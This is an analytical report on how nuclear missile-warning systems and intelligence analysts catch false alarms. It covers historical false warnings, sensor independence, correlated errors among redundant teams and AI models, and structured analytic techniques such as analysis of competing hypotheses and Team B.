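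The trouble continued for another half hour, as the Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter, describes:

- Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by BMEWS.
- At 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles. Soon afterward it showed 220 ICBMs, all of which had supposedly landed already.
- At 32 minutes, the Pentagon ended a threat assessment conference. SAC ended its alert a minute later.

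The cause was a failed computer chip worth 46 cents. NORAD tested its communication lines by continuously sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and stayed clear. Its staff could not see what the other centers were receiving.

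Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognized the error within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the centers were seeing different things. SAC and the Pentagon could check the satellites and the coastal radars directly. But BMEWS data reached them only through NORAD, so they had to rely on NORAD to tell them whether BMEWS had really detected 2,020 missiles.

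The incident continued after the error was recognized. The Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standard procedure, the call also prompted Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post. That aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack.

NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on June 6 the false warnings returned. New software meant to catch the error did not stop it. SAC's displays showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed six missiles, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

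The changes that followed were mostly about comparing sources:

- NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages and stopped using the attack-warning format for line tests.
- NORAD's commander had to release every outgoing warning, according to GAO.
- SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with direct sensor data under most conditions before alerting the bombers. A NORAD talking paper, Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, describes a similar rule, under which SAC would wait for direct data or for NORAD to express enough confidence in the warning.
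- The command centers kept a secure telephone line open, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated.

NORAD also switched to a backup computer that sent every center the same information. This avoided the faulty part but removed the conflicts between screens that had helped officers recognize the error.

The well-known 3 a.m. call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was probably about this incident. An aide woke him to report 2,200 Soviet missiles. Just before Brzezinski was going to telephone the president, the aide called back to say that other warning systems were not showing any launches. The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979, but Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980, and the time of the call fits the June alarm.

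Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, but GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. In 1985 testimony, it described US forces as having come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views can be right, because starting bomber engines is many steps from launching an attack, but an adversary might notice and respond. The repairs did not end the false events, which were still occurring about four years later, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, an abstract of testimony.

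### Petrov's decision in 1983

In the US cases, officers could compare a computer's warning with sensors that showed nothing. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had to judge a warning that came from the sensors themselves. On September 26, 1983, he was on duty at the command center for the country's new warning satellites when the system reported a US missile launch, and then four more. He reported the warning as a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

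According to *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019), Petrov later said that the satellite reports of the launches had carried the highest degree of certainty. He described a "funny feeling in my gut", but also gave a reason: "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles."

Much of the story rests on interviews that Petrov gave years later, and parts of it are disputed, including the role of radar. In some accounts, the lack of radar confirmation helped persuade him that the alarm was false. But Soviet radars could not have detected missiles from the central United States until many minutes after launch. If he decided within the first few minutes, as the story is usually told, a blank radar screen was not yet evidence of a false alarm. It became evidence later, when missiles should have appeared and did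 not.

It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov. According to Sankaran, he disregarded protocol and his judgment helped prevent an accidental war. Skeptics reply that his superiors would have wanted radar confirmation too, so they might have stopped the alarm even if he had reported it as real. They would have had to wait for that confirmation during a very tense month, soon after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner.

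Petrov's reasoning was sound for a surprise attack by a superpower, which would probably involve hundreds of missiles. But it would be a poor general rule, because it would rule out a real attack by a country with few missiles. It also would not have caught the false alarm at NORAD in 1979, when the screens showed a large attack.

### What people had to settle

In 1979 and 1980, the decisive fact was that the sensors had detected no missiles. People still had to check the sensor data and trust it over a detailed picture of an attack. They also had to decide when to end the alert, which in June 1980 took much longer than recognizing the error.

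Two kinds of sensor can agree that a launch is real without settling where the missile will land. In March 1980, Soviet submarines launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported to Brzezinski that the range of possible impact points for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a threat assessment conference and ended it five minutes later, after establishing that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Agreement between the sensors also can't show what a missile carries. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* emphasizes that missile warning is different from detecting a nuclear detonation, and long-range missiles can carry conventional warheads.

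Harold Brown concluded from the 1979 alarm that the system put people in a position to override computer mistakes. The record supports this, but the conditions were favorable. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time or relations had been more tense. During an unrelated test, the satellites could have detected a real launch while the computers displayed a false attack.

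Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews who were good at recognizing bad data could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray signals. Each false alarm gives officers practice in doubting the computer, which could lead them to dismiss a real warning.

### When only one sensor can see the weapon

Some newer weapons make it harder for radar to confirm an attack. China and Russia are fielding hypersonic, low-flying missiles that US ground radars cannot track in time to give warning, according to the Mitchell Institute (2022), an aerospace think tank. A distant radar can detect a ballistic missile because it climbs far above the atmosphere, but the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is much closer.

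Satellites may still detect the launch, but without a radar track to confirm it, the crew has only one kind of sensor to rely on. In the invented example, this lowers the chance that an alarm is real from 91 percent to 1 percent. Hayes also doubts that a warning system focused on ballistic missiles can track cruise missiles and drones. The Mitchell Institute wants a more varied set of sensors. More infrared satellites would improve tracking but would not by themselves restore confirmation from a sensor that relies on a different physical effect.

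An adversary could also attack the sensors. The Mitchell Institute warns that China and Russia are fielding weapons that can damage or destroy warning satellites. Slides by the physicist Postol (2022) illustrate how a high-altitude nuclear explosion could block a Russian warning radar's signal. X-rays from the explosion would ionize the air 60 to 80 kilometers up, and that air would absorb the signal.

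An empty radar screen can mean that there is nothing to detect or that the radar has been blinded. In 1979, officers could trust the lack of detections because they knew that the satellites and radars were working. Crews need a way to check whether sensors are working that does not depend on the warning display. Even then, a sensor failure in a crisis is ambiguous, because the cause could be a broken part or the first step of an attack.

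### When software merges the two sources

Software that combines satellite and radar data before a person sees them can help by matching a faint heat signature with a faint radar track when neither crew would have reported its own signal alone. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine data from many sensors in this way, reducing false alarms and speeding up confirmation.

When software combines sensor data, two sources can stop being independent without anyone noticing. An operator who sees "missile, 97 percent confidence" cannot tell whether the satellite and the radar each support that conclusion or whether the software has used a strong satellite signal to interpret a doubtful radar return. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* judges that Chinese interest in combining data from different sensors, and optimism about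 AI's ability to recognize false alarms, could undermine dual phenomenology in China.

The earlier example shows roughly how good such software would have to be. Suppose it makes each sensor's false alarms ten times rarer, but the second sensor still repeats 10 percent of the first one's. A confirmed alarm then has about a 49 percent chance of being real, compared with 91 percent for the two original sensors working independently. To reach 91 percent, the software would have to make each sensor's false alarms about a hundred times rarer.

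Designers can get some of the benefit of combining sensor data without giving up the independent check. Each sensor's data could go through separate software to a separate display, with the combined picture shown alongside. A crew could then see what the radar reported before the satellite data influenced it. SAC had a version of this in 1980, with direct sensor data next to NORAD's processed warning, but its duty officer had orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. The separate data could not prevent that first reaction until SAC changed the order and required the officer to compare the two.

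## Do separate teams of analysts help if they use the same tools?

Separate teams of analysts help less if they use the same tools, because a fault in a tool can mislead every team at once. They can still catch mistakes that only one team makes. Using parallel teams applies the idea behind dual phenomenology to people, so the value of a second team depends on how often both teams are wrong in the same cases.

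No published experiment appears to have tested such cells in nuclear warning. The evidence comes mostly from software engineering, flight simulators and AI research.

### Why a majority should beat one analyst

The mathematical case goes back to the French philosopher Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) explains, if voters are each right more often than chance and vote independently, their majority becomes more accurate as more voters are added.

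Suppose five analysts answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong if at least three analysts are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9 percent.

Now suppose all five use a tool that misleads all of them at once in 3 percent of cases, while each analyst is still wrong 10 percent of the time overall. In the other 97 percent of cases, each is wrong with probability 0.07 / 0.97, or about 7.2 percent, and a majority is wrong about 0.34 percent of the time. Overall, a majority is wrong in 0.03 + (0.97 × 0.0034), or about 3.3 percent, of cases.

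| Number of analysts | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 3.0% |

Adding more analysts never brings the last column below 3 percent. A manager who checked each analyst's record separately would not notice the problem, because each analyst is wrong 10 percent of the time in both columns. To see it, the manager would have to compare which cases the analysts got wrong.

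Engineers see the same limit in redundant hardware. Jones (2025) estimates in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA presentation, that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. Adding more identical units after the first two or three usually improves reliability little.

### Independent programmers who made the same mistakes

In the 1980s, some engineers wanted several teams to write the same safety-critical program separately, so that a system could run all the versions and use the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. The task was close to missile warning. Each program had to read simulated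 radar echoes, decide whether they came from a threat and signal whether to launch an interceptor.

Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 cases with multiple failures.

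Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. The most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. One explanation Knight and Leveson give is that some parts of a problem are harder, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which engineers had already corrected after an earlier experiment. An ambiguous intelligence report could likewise lead two separate analyst cells to make the same mistake.

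In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They tested 48 programs, written in three programming languages by models from several companies. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million tests, whereas about 115 would be expected if the failures were independent. Programs from different AI systems often failed on exactly the same inputs.

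Voting still helped. Groups of three failed 131 tests on average, compared with 387 for single programs. The worst group failed 419 tests, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed errors that only one program in a group made, but not errors that two of the three shared.

Separate teams that use the same tools help less than they would if their errors were independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 AI models on 224 programming problems. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30 percent.

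Two answers can also be useful without a vote. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 control system that disconnected when its two programs disagreed, and Swedish railway signals that turned red when theirs did. A warning center has no equally safe fallback. Holding back a disputed report could hide a real attack, while releasing it as confirmed could provoke a response to a false alarm. The cells could instead forward both answers, marked as disputed.

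### Two people at one screen

A second person watching the same automation appears to add little. In Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, 48 two-person crews and 48 people working alone used a simplified flight simulator. An automated aid told them when to respond to events, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The participants, all students, knew that the aid was imperfect and that their gauges and maps were always accurate.

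On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either figure. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction did not help either. Training that explained automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after normal training, but had no effect on missed events.

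Both members of each crew watched the same screen, only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. The experiment is therefore better evidence about putting a second officer at the same console than about putting one in a parallel cell in another room.

Groups may do better when they have time to discuss a case. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, suggests that an algorithm may have worked well partly because teams, most with four to six workers, made the decisions. However, the researchers could not compare teams directly with individuals.

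### AI models tend to be wrong together

Two teams that buy AI from different companies may still get the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

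Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with the same architecture. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A center that buys the best available model for each team may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, objects that whether models agree too much depends on the baseline researchers choose. Models may be wrong together because a question is hard, and accounting for difficulty can drastically change the conclusion. For a warning center, the cause of a shared error affects the remedy more than the size of the risk. If both teams mistake a military exercise for preparations to attack, both have failed, whatever the cause. Switching one team to a model from a different supplier might correct a flaw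 that both models learned from similar data, but it would not make ambiguous evidence clearer.

Later research has estimated how many independent opinions a group of models is worth. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) examined ten models that judged the quality of other AI systems' answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, which made the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. A standard formula gives the same result: *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. At 0.21, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The most accurate models' errors were even more strongly correlated. In *Nine Judges*, nine models were worth only about 2.2 independent votes.

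A vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so on about 14 percent, some model had the right answer but the vote was wrong. This is a good reason to report a minority view instead of discarding it after a vote.

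All these results come from language models, so they are most relevant to intelligence analysts who use such models to search or summarize reports. Missile-tracking software may behave differently.

### Can extra people make a system less safe?

Sagan, who studied the 1979 false alarm, also argued that adding safeguards can make a system more dangerous. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) discusses proposals to post more guards at US nuclear facilities after the September 11 attacks, but its argument also applies to analysts.

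An extra component can introduce a new way for the whole system to fail. A second aircraft engine can keep a plane flying if the first one stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Sagan writes that Boeing chose two engines for its 777, rather than three or more, because its analysis showed that two carried a lower risk of serious accidents. NORAD's line tests were also meant as a safeguard, but they contributed to the false alarms of June 1980.

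People may also work less carefully when they know that others will check. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the failure.

Sagan's third concern is that a backup encourages people to take greater risks. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers at the company that made its boosters wanted to postpone the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds after an official reminded them that each booster joint had a second rubber seal. The cold reduced the resilience of both seals. A commander with two analyst cells might similarly accept weaker evidence from each, trusting the other to catch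 any mistake.

Critics accepted that these effects exist but questioned their size. Sagan had illustrated the problem with guards who are each 75 percent effective alone and lose 15 percentage points for every colleague added, so that six guards achieve nothing. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that if each new guard instead reduces everyone's current effectiveness by 15 percent, the force is much more effective than in Sagan's version and its effectiveness never falls to zero. Bunn found no public data showing which assumption is closer to the truth and recommended measuring the effect in exercises.

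Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, reached a similar middle position. An extra component generally reduces the risk of failure, but because its failures are rarely independent, the reduction is usually smaller than the half that some managers expect. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought the earlier criticism had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy.

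In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three effects. Only common-mode failure, modeled as guards who secretly worked for the attackers, made extra guards counterproductive. Shirking wasted effort and made that problem worse. Greater risk-taking did no harm by itself but left the system more vulnerable. The simulation isn't backed by field data, but its results, like those of the software experiments, point to shared failure as the main danger.

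Shirking is probably easier to control, because a cell that has to submit its own written answer cannot leave the work to the other cell as easily as one of a hundred spacecraft reviewers can leave it to the rest.

### How to make the cells differ

Knight and Leveson suggested that software engineers look for common failures and design them out, as hardware engineers do, instead of hoping that separate teams will happen to differ. The most useful way to make analyst cells differ is probably to give them different evidence. One cell could start with satellite images and the other with intercepted communications, and both could see the full file after reporting. However, each cell would start with less evidence and may miss a pattern that is visible only when the sources are combined.

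Using several models and suppliers costs more than using one. Writing N independent versions of a program has traditionally cost about N times as much as writing one, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), although AI has made programs much cheaper to write. A warning center would also have to pay for security reviews, integration and maintenance for each supplier.

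Brand names are a poor guide to how much models differ, so buyers should measure the difference. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing pairs of their answers together, because answers that share patterns compress better. Pairs of models that shared the fewest patterns had about half as much above-chance agreement on wrong answers as pairs that shared the most. Developers could also deliberately train models to differ. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that standard training often fails to produce this diversity on its own.

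Each cell should record its answer, confidence and main evidence before conferring with the other. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes earlier experiments in which people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing an AI's recommendation. Recording takes some time, and analysts may become reluctant to change an answer once it is in writing. Some will also try to get around the rule. Norman observes that the most dedicated workers defeat safeguards that slow their work. Software can lock each answer until both are in, but an analyst facing a deadline might still phone the other cell.

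### One cell without AI

A cell with no AI gives the strongest protection against a fault in the AI, but it also creates the most work. In the earlier example, five analysts with a shared tool would be wrong on about 33 of 1,000 questions. Suppose a cell without the tool is wrong 20 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs. It would disagree with them on about 27 of those 33 errors, but it would also be wrong on about 193 questions that they had answered correctly. The center would have to investigate about 220 disagreements to find the 27 errors.

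This could be worthwhile for a few key judgments a week, but not for every one of the thousands of missile events that the Missile Warning Center handles. Staffing is expensive too. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so a cell of three needs at least 13 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave or training. A strategic warning cell that worked office hours in calm periods would need far fewer.

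The cell is free of AI only if no AI has selected or altered its evidence. Its analysts would need the original reports and sensor data, not just a combined feed like the one the Defense Innovation Unit requested in 2026. A single cell without AI is a compromise for a military that has already decided to automate. Leveson (2019) would go further in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* and ban AI from NC3 because engineers cannot show that it is trustworthy enough.

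### Finding what the cells share

A register of shared components would list each cell's sensors, data feeds, models, software, suppliers and training courses. Tieman and Markou argue for comparing whole configurations, including a model's instructions, memory and tools. Officials could then see, for example, that products from two companies use the same underlying model. Somebody would have to update the register after every software change, suppliers might refuse to disclose details, and the list would be very useful to an adversary.

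A register would also miss links that nobody has disclosed. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Tests could reveal hidden links between two cells of analysts. Testers would give both cells the same corrupted inputs, such as false launch reports or altered intelligence summaries, and record which ones each cell accepted. If each cell accepts 10 of 100 corrupted inputs and their errors are independent, about one input should fool both. If six do, that is strong evidence of a shared weakness. The tests take analysts away from their normal work and require realistic false data. They also need a system separate from the live one, because test data can cause a false alarm if it enters the live system, as happened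 at NORAD in 1979.

Passing the tests would not prove that the cells are independent. If the two cells were never fooled at the same time in 300 tests, the true rate of joint failure could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent. False warnings convincing enough to reach the president must be extremely rare, and Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failures must be that rare.

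### What independence remains

Teams that use the same sensors can still catch a misreading, a hasty conclusion or a fault in one team's software, but they can't reliably catch a false signal that reaches both. In 1983, a second Soviet crew looking at Petrov's satellite data would have seen the same five false launches. It could have helped only by reasoning about them differently or by asking for other evidence.

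Analysts trained in the same doctrine will probably consider the same explanations and overlook the same alternatives. The programmers in the 1986 experiment made the same mistakes even though they came from two universities. A center could recruit one cell from another agency or bring in outsiders, as the CIA did with its "Team B" in 1976, but outsiders need security clearances and time to learn the sources.

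A shared commander can push both cells toward the same answer by letting people know what he expects, even if the cells never communicate. Separate commanders would reduce this pressure, but someone would then have to decide whose assessment counts. If one commander has to supervise both cells, a rule could require both written answers to go to the next level unedited.

Each shared cause sets its own minimum error rate. Suppose that, of the 3 percent in the earlier example, 2 points come from a shared AI model and 1 point from misleading sensor data. Giving the cells different models could remove much of the error from the shared model, but none of the error from the sensor data. To assess a missile already in flight, both cells would depend on the same few sensors, so a direct line to a second kind of sensor is probably worth more than a second cell. Strategic warning draws on many more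 sources, so a second cell is more likely to find an error there.

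## Does required alternative analysis improve intelligence judgments?

Nobody has shown that requiring alternative analysis makes intelligence judgments more accurate. It does make the reasoning easier to check and can lead analysts to consider explanations they would otherwise have missed. That could be valuable in strategic warning, where two analyst cells with the same training may overlook the same alternative.

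Agencies often do alternative analysis using structured analytic techniques, set procedures for exposing assumptions and testing alternative explanations. US agencies have used these techniques more since they wrongly concluded, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

### What US law requires

The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act* (U.S. Congress, 2004) created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to coordinate the US intelligence agencies. Three sections deal with the quality of analysis:

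- Section 1017 requires the director to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis "as appropriate".
- Section 1019 requires a person or office to review finished intelligence regularly. Reviewers should check whether analysts separated evidence from assumptions and included alternatives where appropriate. They may not help produce the reports themselves, and they must survey analysts about objectivity every year.
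- Section 1020 requires the director to name an official whom ODNI's analysts can approach about bias or political pressure.

The act gives the director a lot of discretion. It sets no minimum number of staff or reviews, and it lets agencies decide when alternative analysis is "appropriate". Sections 1017 and 1020 each required only one report to Congress.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), turns these duties into rules for written intelligence. Analysts must identify and assess plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely event could have very large effects, as a nuclear attack would. They should also list indicators that would make each alternative more or less likely. The directive does not prescribe a technique and lets analysts adapt the standards to the time available. It probably does not cover a missile warning crew's reports, which are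 operational messages rather than intelligence analysis.

The directive also gives analysts standard terms for probability, but these are too coarse for nuclear warning. The lowest term, "almost no chance", covers 1 to 5 percent. An analyst who thinks the chance of an attack has risen from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 has no standard term for either figure.

Analysts at other agencies can take complaints to ODNI's ombuds, the official who handles concerns about objectivity, if their own agency's procedures fail or would not keep the complaint confidential. The ombuds operates independently but reports to ODNI's deputy director for mission integration. In *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, a highly critical history of ODNI, Curlee and Feinberg (2026) object that the ombuds answers to the same leaders who would apply any political pressure. They think the directive improved analysis only modestly,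 mainly by making reports from different agencies easier to compare.

### Three techniques on one question

Suppose satellites show that a country's mobile missiles have left their garrison. The country normally stores its warheads separately from its missiles. Analysts think it could be preparing to attack, holding an exercise, or hiding the missiles because it fears an attack.

The last explanation is easy to miss. In 1983, parts of the Soviet armed forces went on unusual alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that simulated nuclear war. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, recommended against raising US readiness in response. As Sankaran recounts, a presidential advisory board later called his decision "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". Perroots made the right choice without knowing how alarmed the Soviet side might be.

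**Analysis of competing hypotheses** compares every piece of evidence with every explanation. Analysts then concentrate on evidence that counts against an explanation, because the same evidence can often fit several. An invented example might look like this:

| Evidence | Preparing to attack | Exercise | Hiding from an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles left the garrison | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
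| Air defense units went on alert | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Warheads stayed in storage | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Leaders kept to their public schedule | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| No exercise was announced, unlike in past years | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Inconsistent items | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The exercise explanation has the least evidence against it. The first two rows do not help choose between the explanations, even though an alert air defense unit may look alarming on its own. The result depends on the warhead row, because without it each explanation would have one inconsistent item.

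**A key assumptions check** would examine that dependence. Analysts write down what must be true for their conclusion to hold, then ask why they believe it and what would show it was false. They may be assuming that satellites cover every storage site, that the crews could not have moved warheads under cloud cover, and that the country still stores its warheads separately. If the last satellite pass over one site was four days ago, the analysts have a specific reason to request another image.

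**Devil's advocacy** assigns someone to argue against the prevailing conclusion. If most analysts believe that the missiles are on exercise, the advocate makes the best case for an attack. The advocate would rely mainly on the missing announcement and might add that an exercise is good cover for real preparations. If most analysts expect an attack, the advocate argues for one of the other explanations. The technique can therefore push a warning staff toward alarm or restraint, depending on what the staff already believes.

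All three techniques depend on the evidence that analysts start with. If an AI tool left out a report that the warheads had moved, analysts could miss the movement even if they used all three.

### What happens when researchers test the techniques

The RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that no agency routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis. Agencies reviewed samples of their reports for quality, but those reviews did not assess whether the judgments were accurate.

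Earlier experiments had mixed results. In 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. In 2004, the research organization Mitre found that analysis of competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, but only among participants with no professional intelligence background.

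A small RAND review found that reports using structured techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes than other reports. Only a minority of reports used the techniques, and the logic was not always clear. The review cannot show that the techniques caused the difference, since analysts may use them more often on questions that already have many possible outcomes.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested analysis of competing hypotheses more directly. Two groups of intelligence analysts from the same cohort completed a probability task. One group had recently been trained in the technique and used it, and the other had not been trained in it. The trained group was better at judging how useful each piece of information was, but its probability judgments were slightly less accurate.

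One reason may be that the technique has no step for considering how common each explanation is. Dhami (2019) points out that the technique's results will diverge from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. In the missile example, suppose that out of 100 past departures from garrison, 90 were exercises, nine were attempts to hide and one was preparation for an attack. The country fails to announce 20 percent of its exercises, and it never announces attempts to hide or preparations for an attack.

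If the missing announcement is the only evidence, the technique ranks an exercise last because it is the only explanation inconsistent with that evidence. But of the 100 departures, 18 would be unannounced exercises (90 × 0.2), 9 attempts to hide and 1 preparation for an attack. An exercise is still the most likely explanation, at 18 out of 28, or 64 percent. The chance of an attack is still low, but it has risen from 1 percent to about 4 percent, which a commander would want to know.

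Mandel and colleagues got much better results by correcting the analysts' probabilities afterward. Many analysts had given probabilities that did not add up to 100 percent. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they did, a step called coherentization, and then averaged them across analysts. Together, the two steps reduced the average error by 61 percent.

In a simple version, one analyst gives an attack 20 percent, an exercise 60 percent and hiding 40 percent, for a total of 120. Subtracting a third of the 20-point excess over 100 from each gives about 13, 53 and 33 percent. A second analyst gives 10, 50 and 10 percent, for a total of 70, and adding 10 points to each gives 20, 60 and 20. Averaging the two adjusted sets gives about 17 percent for an attack, 57 for an exercise and 27 for hiding.

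Averaging takes seconds once analysts have recorded their views separately, so a warning staff could do it even in a fast-moving crisis. But like a majority vote, an average cannot correct a shared error and can hide a minority view. If nine analysts put the chance of an attack at 5 percent and one puts it at 80, the average is 12.5 percent, and leaders should hear about the 80 as well. The experiment also used a task with a correct answer, which real warning questions rarely have at the time.

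Supporters of structured techniques reply that the techniques have purposes besides accuracy. A written table lets a reader see which evidence mattered, try different assumptions and challenge the conclusion. After a false alarm, it would also give investigators an audit trail. Many analysts complain that the techniques take too long, but Artner and colleagues report that supporters expect early use to save time later in editing and coordination.

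The argument about transparency is fairly strong for nuclear warning, where a commander may have to decide how far to trust a conclusion from people in another building. But it holds only if analysts fill in the table before they reach a conclusion. An analyst who has already decided can easily fill in the table to match, and the audit trail will then record reasoning that never took place.

### Team B

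In 1976 the CIA tried alternative analysis on a larger scale. A presidential advisory board believed official estimates understated the Soviet nuclear threat. George H. W. Bush, then CIA director, agreed to let outside experts assess the same secret evidence as the government's analysts. The outsiders became known as Team B and the government analysts as Team A.

Two of Team B's three panels examined technical questions, low-altitude air defense and the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet strategic aims, and most later arguments about Team B are about this panel. According to the panel's own report, the organizers deliberately chose members known to take a more somber view of the Soviet threat than the official consensus.

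The panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted nuclear superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It accused official analysts of "mirror imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did. This was a reasonable criticism, and an outside team's purpose is to challenge such assumptions.

But the panel also made large errors, all in the direction its members already leaned. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, roughly twice the actual number. It found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a way to detect submarines without sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway. This reasoning is dangerous in a warning center because staff who used it could never treat a lack of evidence as a reason to doubt an attack.

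The selection of members also made the panel's conclusion hard to interpret. If an organizer picks people because they believe a threat is serious, their agreement that it is serious provides almost no evidence about the threat. Their specific arguments could still be valuable, but only to readers who checked them one by one. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee supported the idea of competing analysis but criticized the panel's narrow membership.

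The two teams were also unevenly matched. Team A's analysts were mostly younger and less well known, and by most accounts they did badly in face-to-face debate with the outsiders. The official estimate that year was more pessimistic than earlier ones, though people still dispute how much Team B contributed to the change. An organizer who wanted a fairer test could choose members with a range of views and have both teams submit written answers before meeting.

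### Assigned dissent

Everyone knows that a devil's advocate is playing a role, which avoids one of Team B's problems but causes another. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared small groups in which one member sincerely held a minority opinion with groups in which one member had been assigned to argue it. The sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking. In related research, people who heard an assigned advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held.

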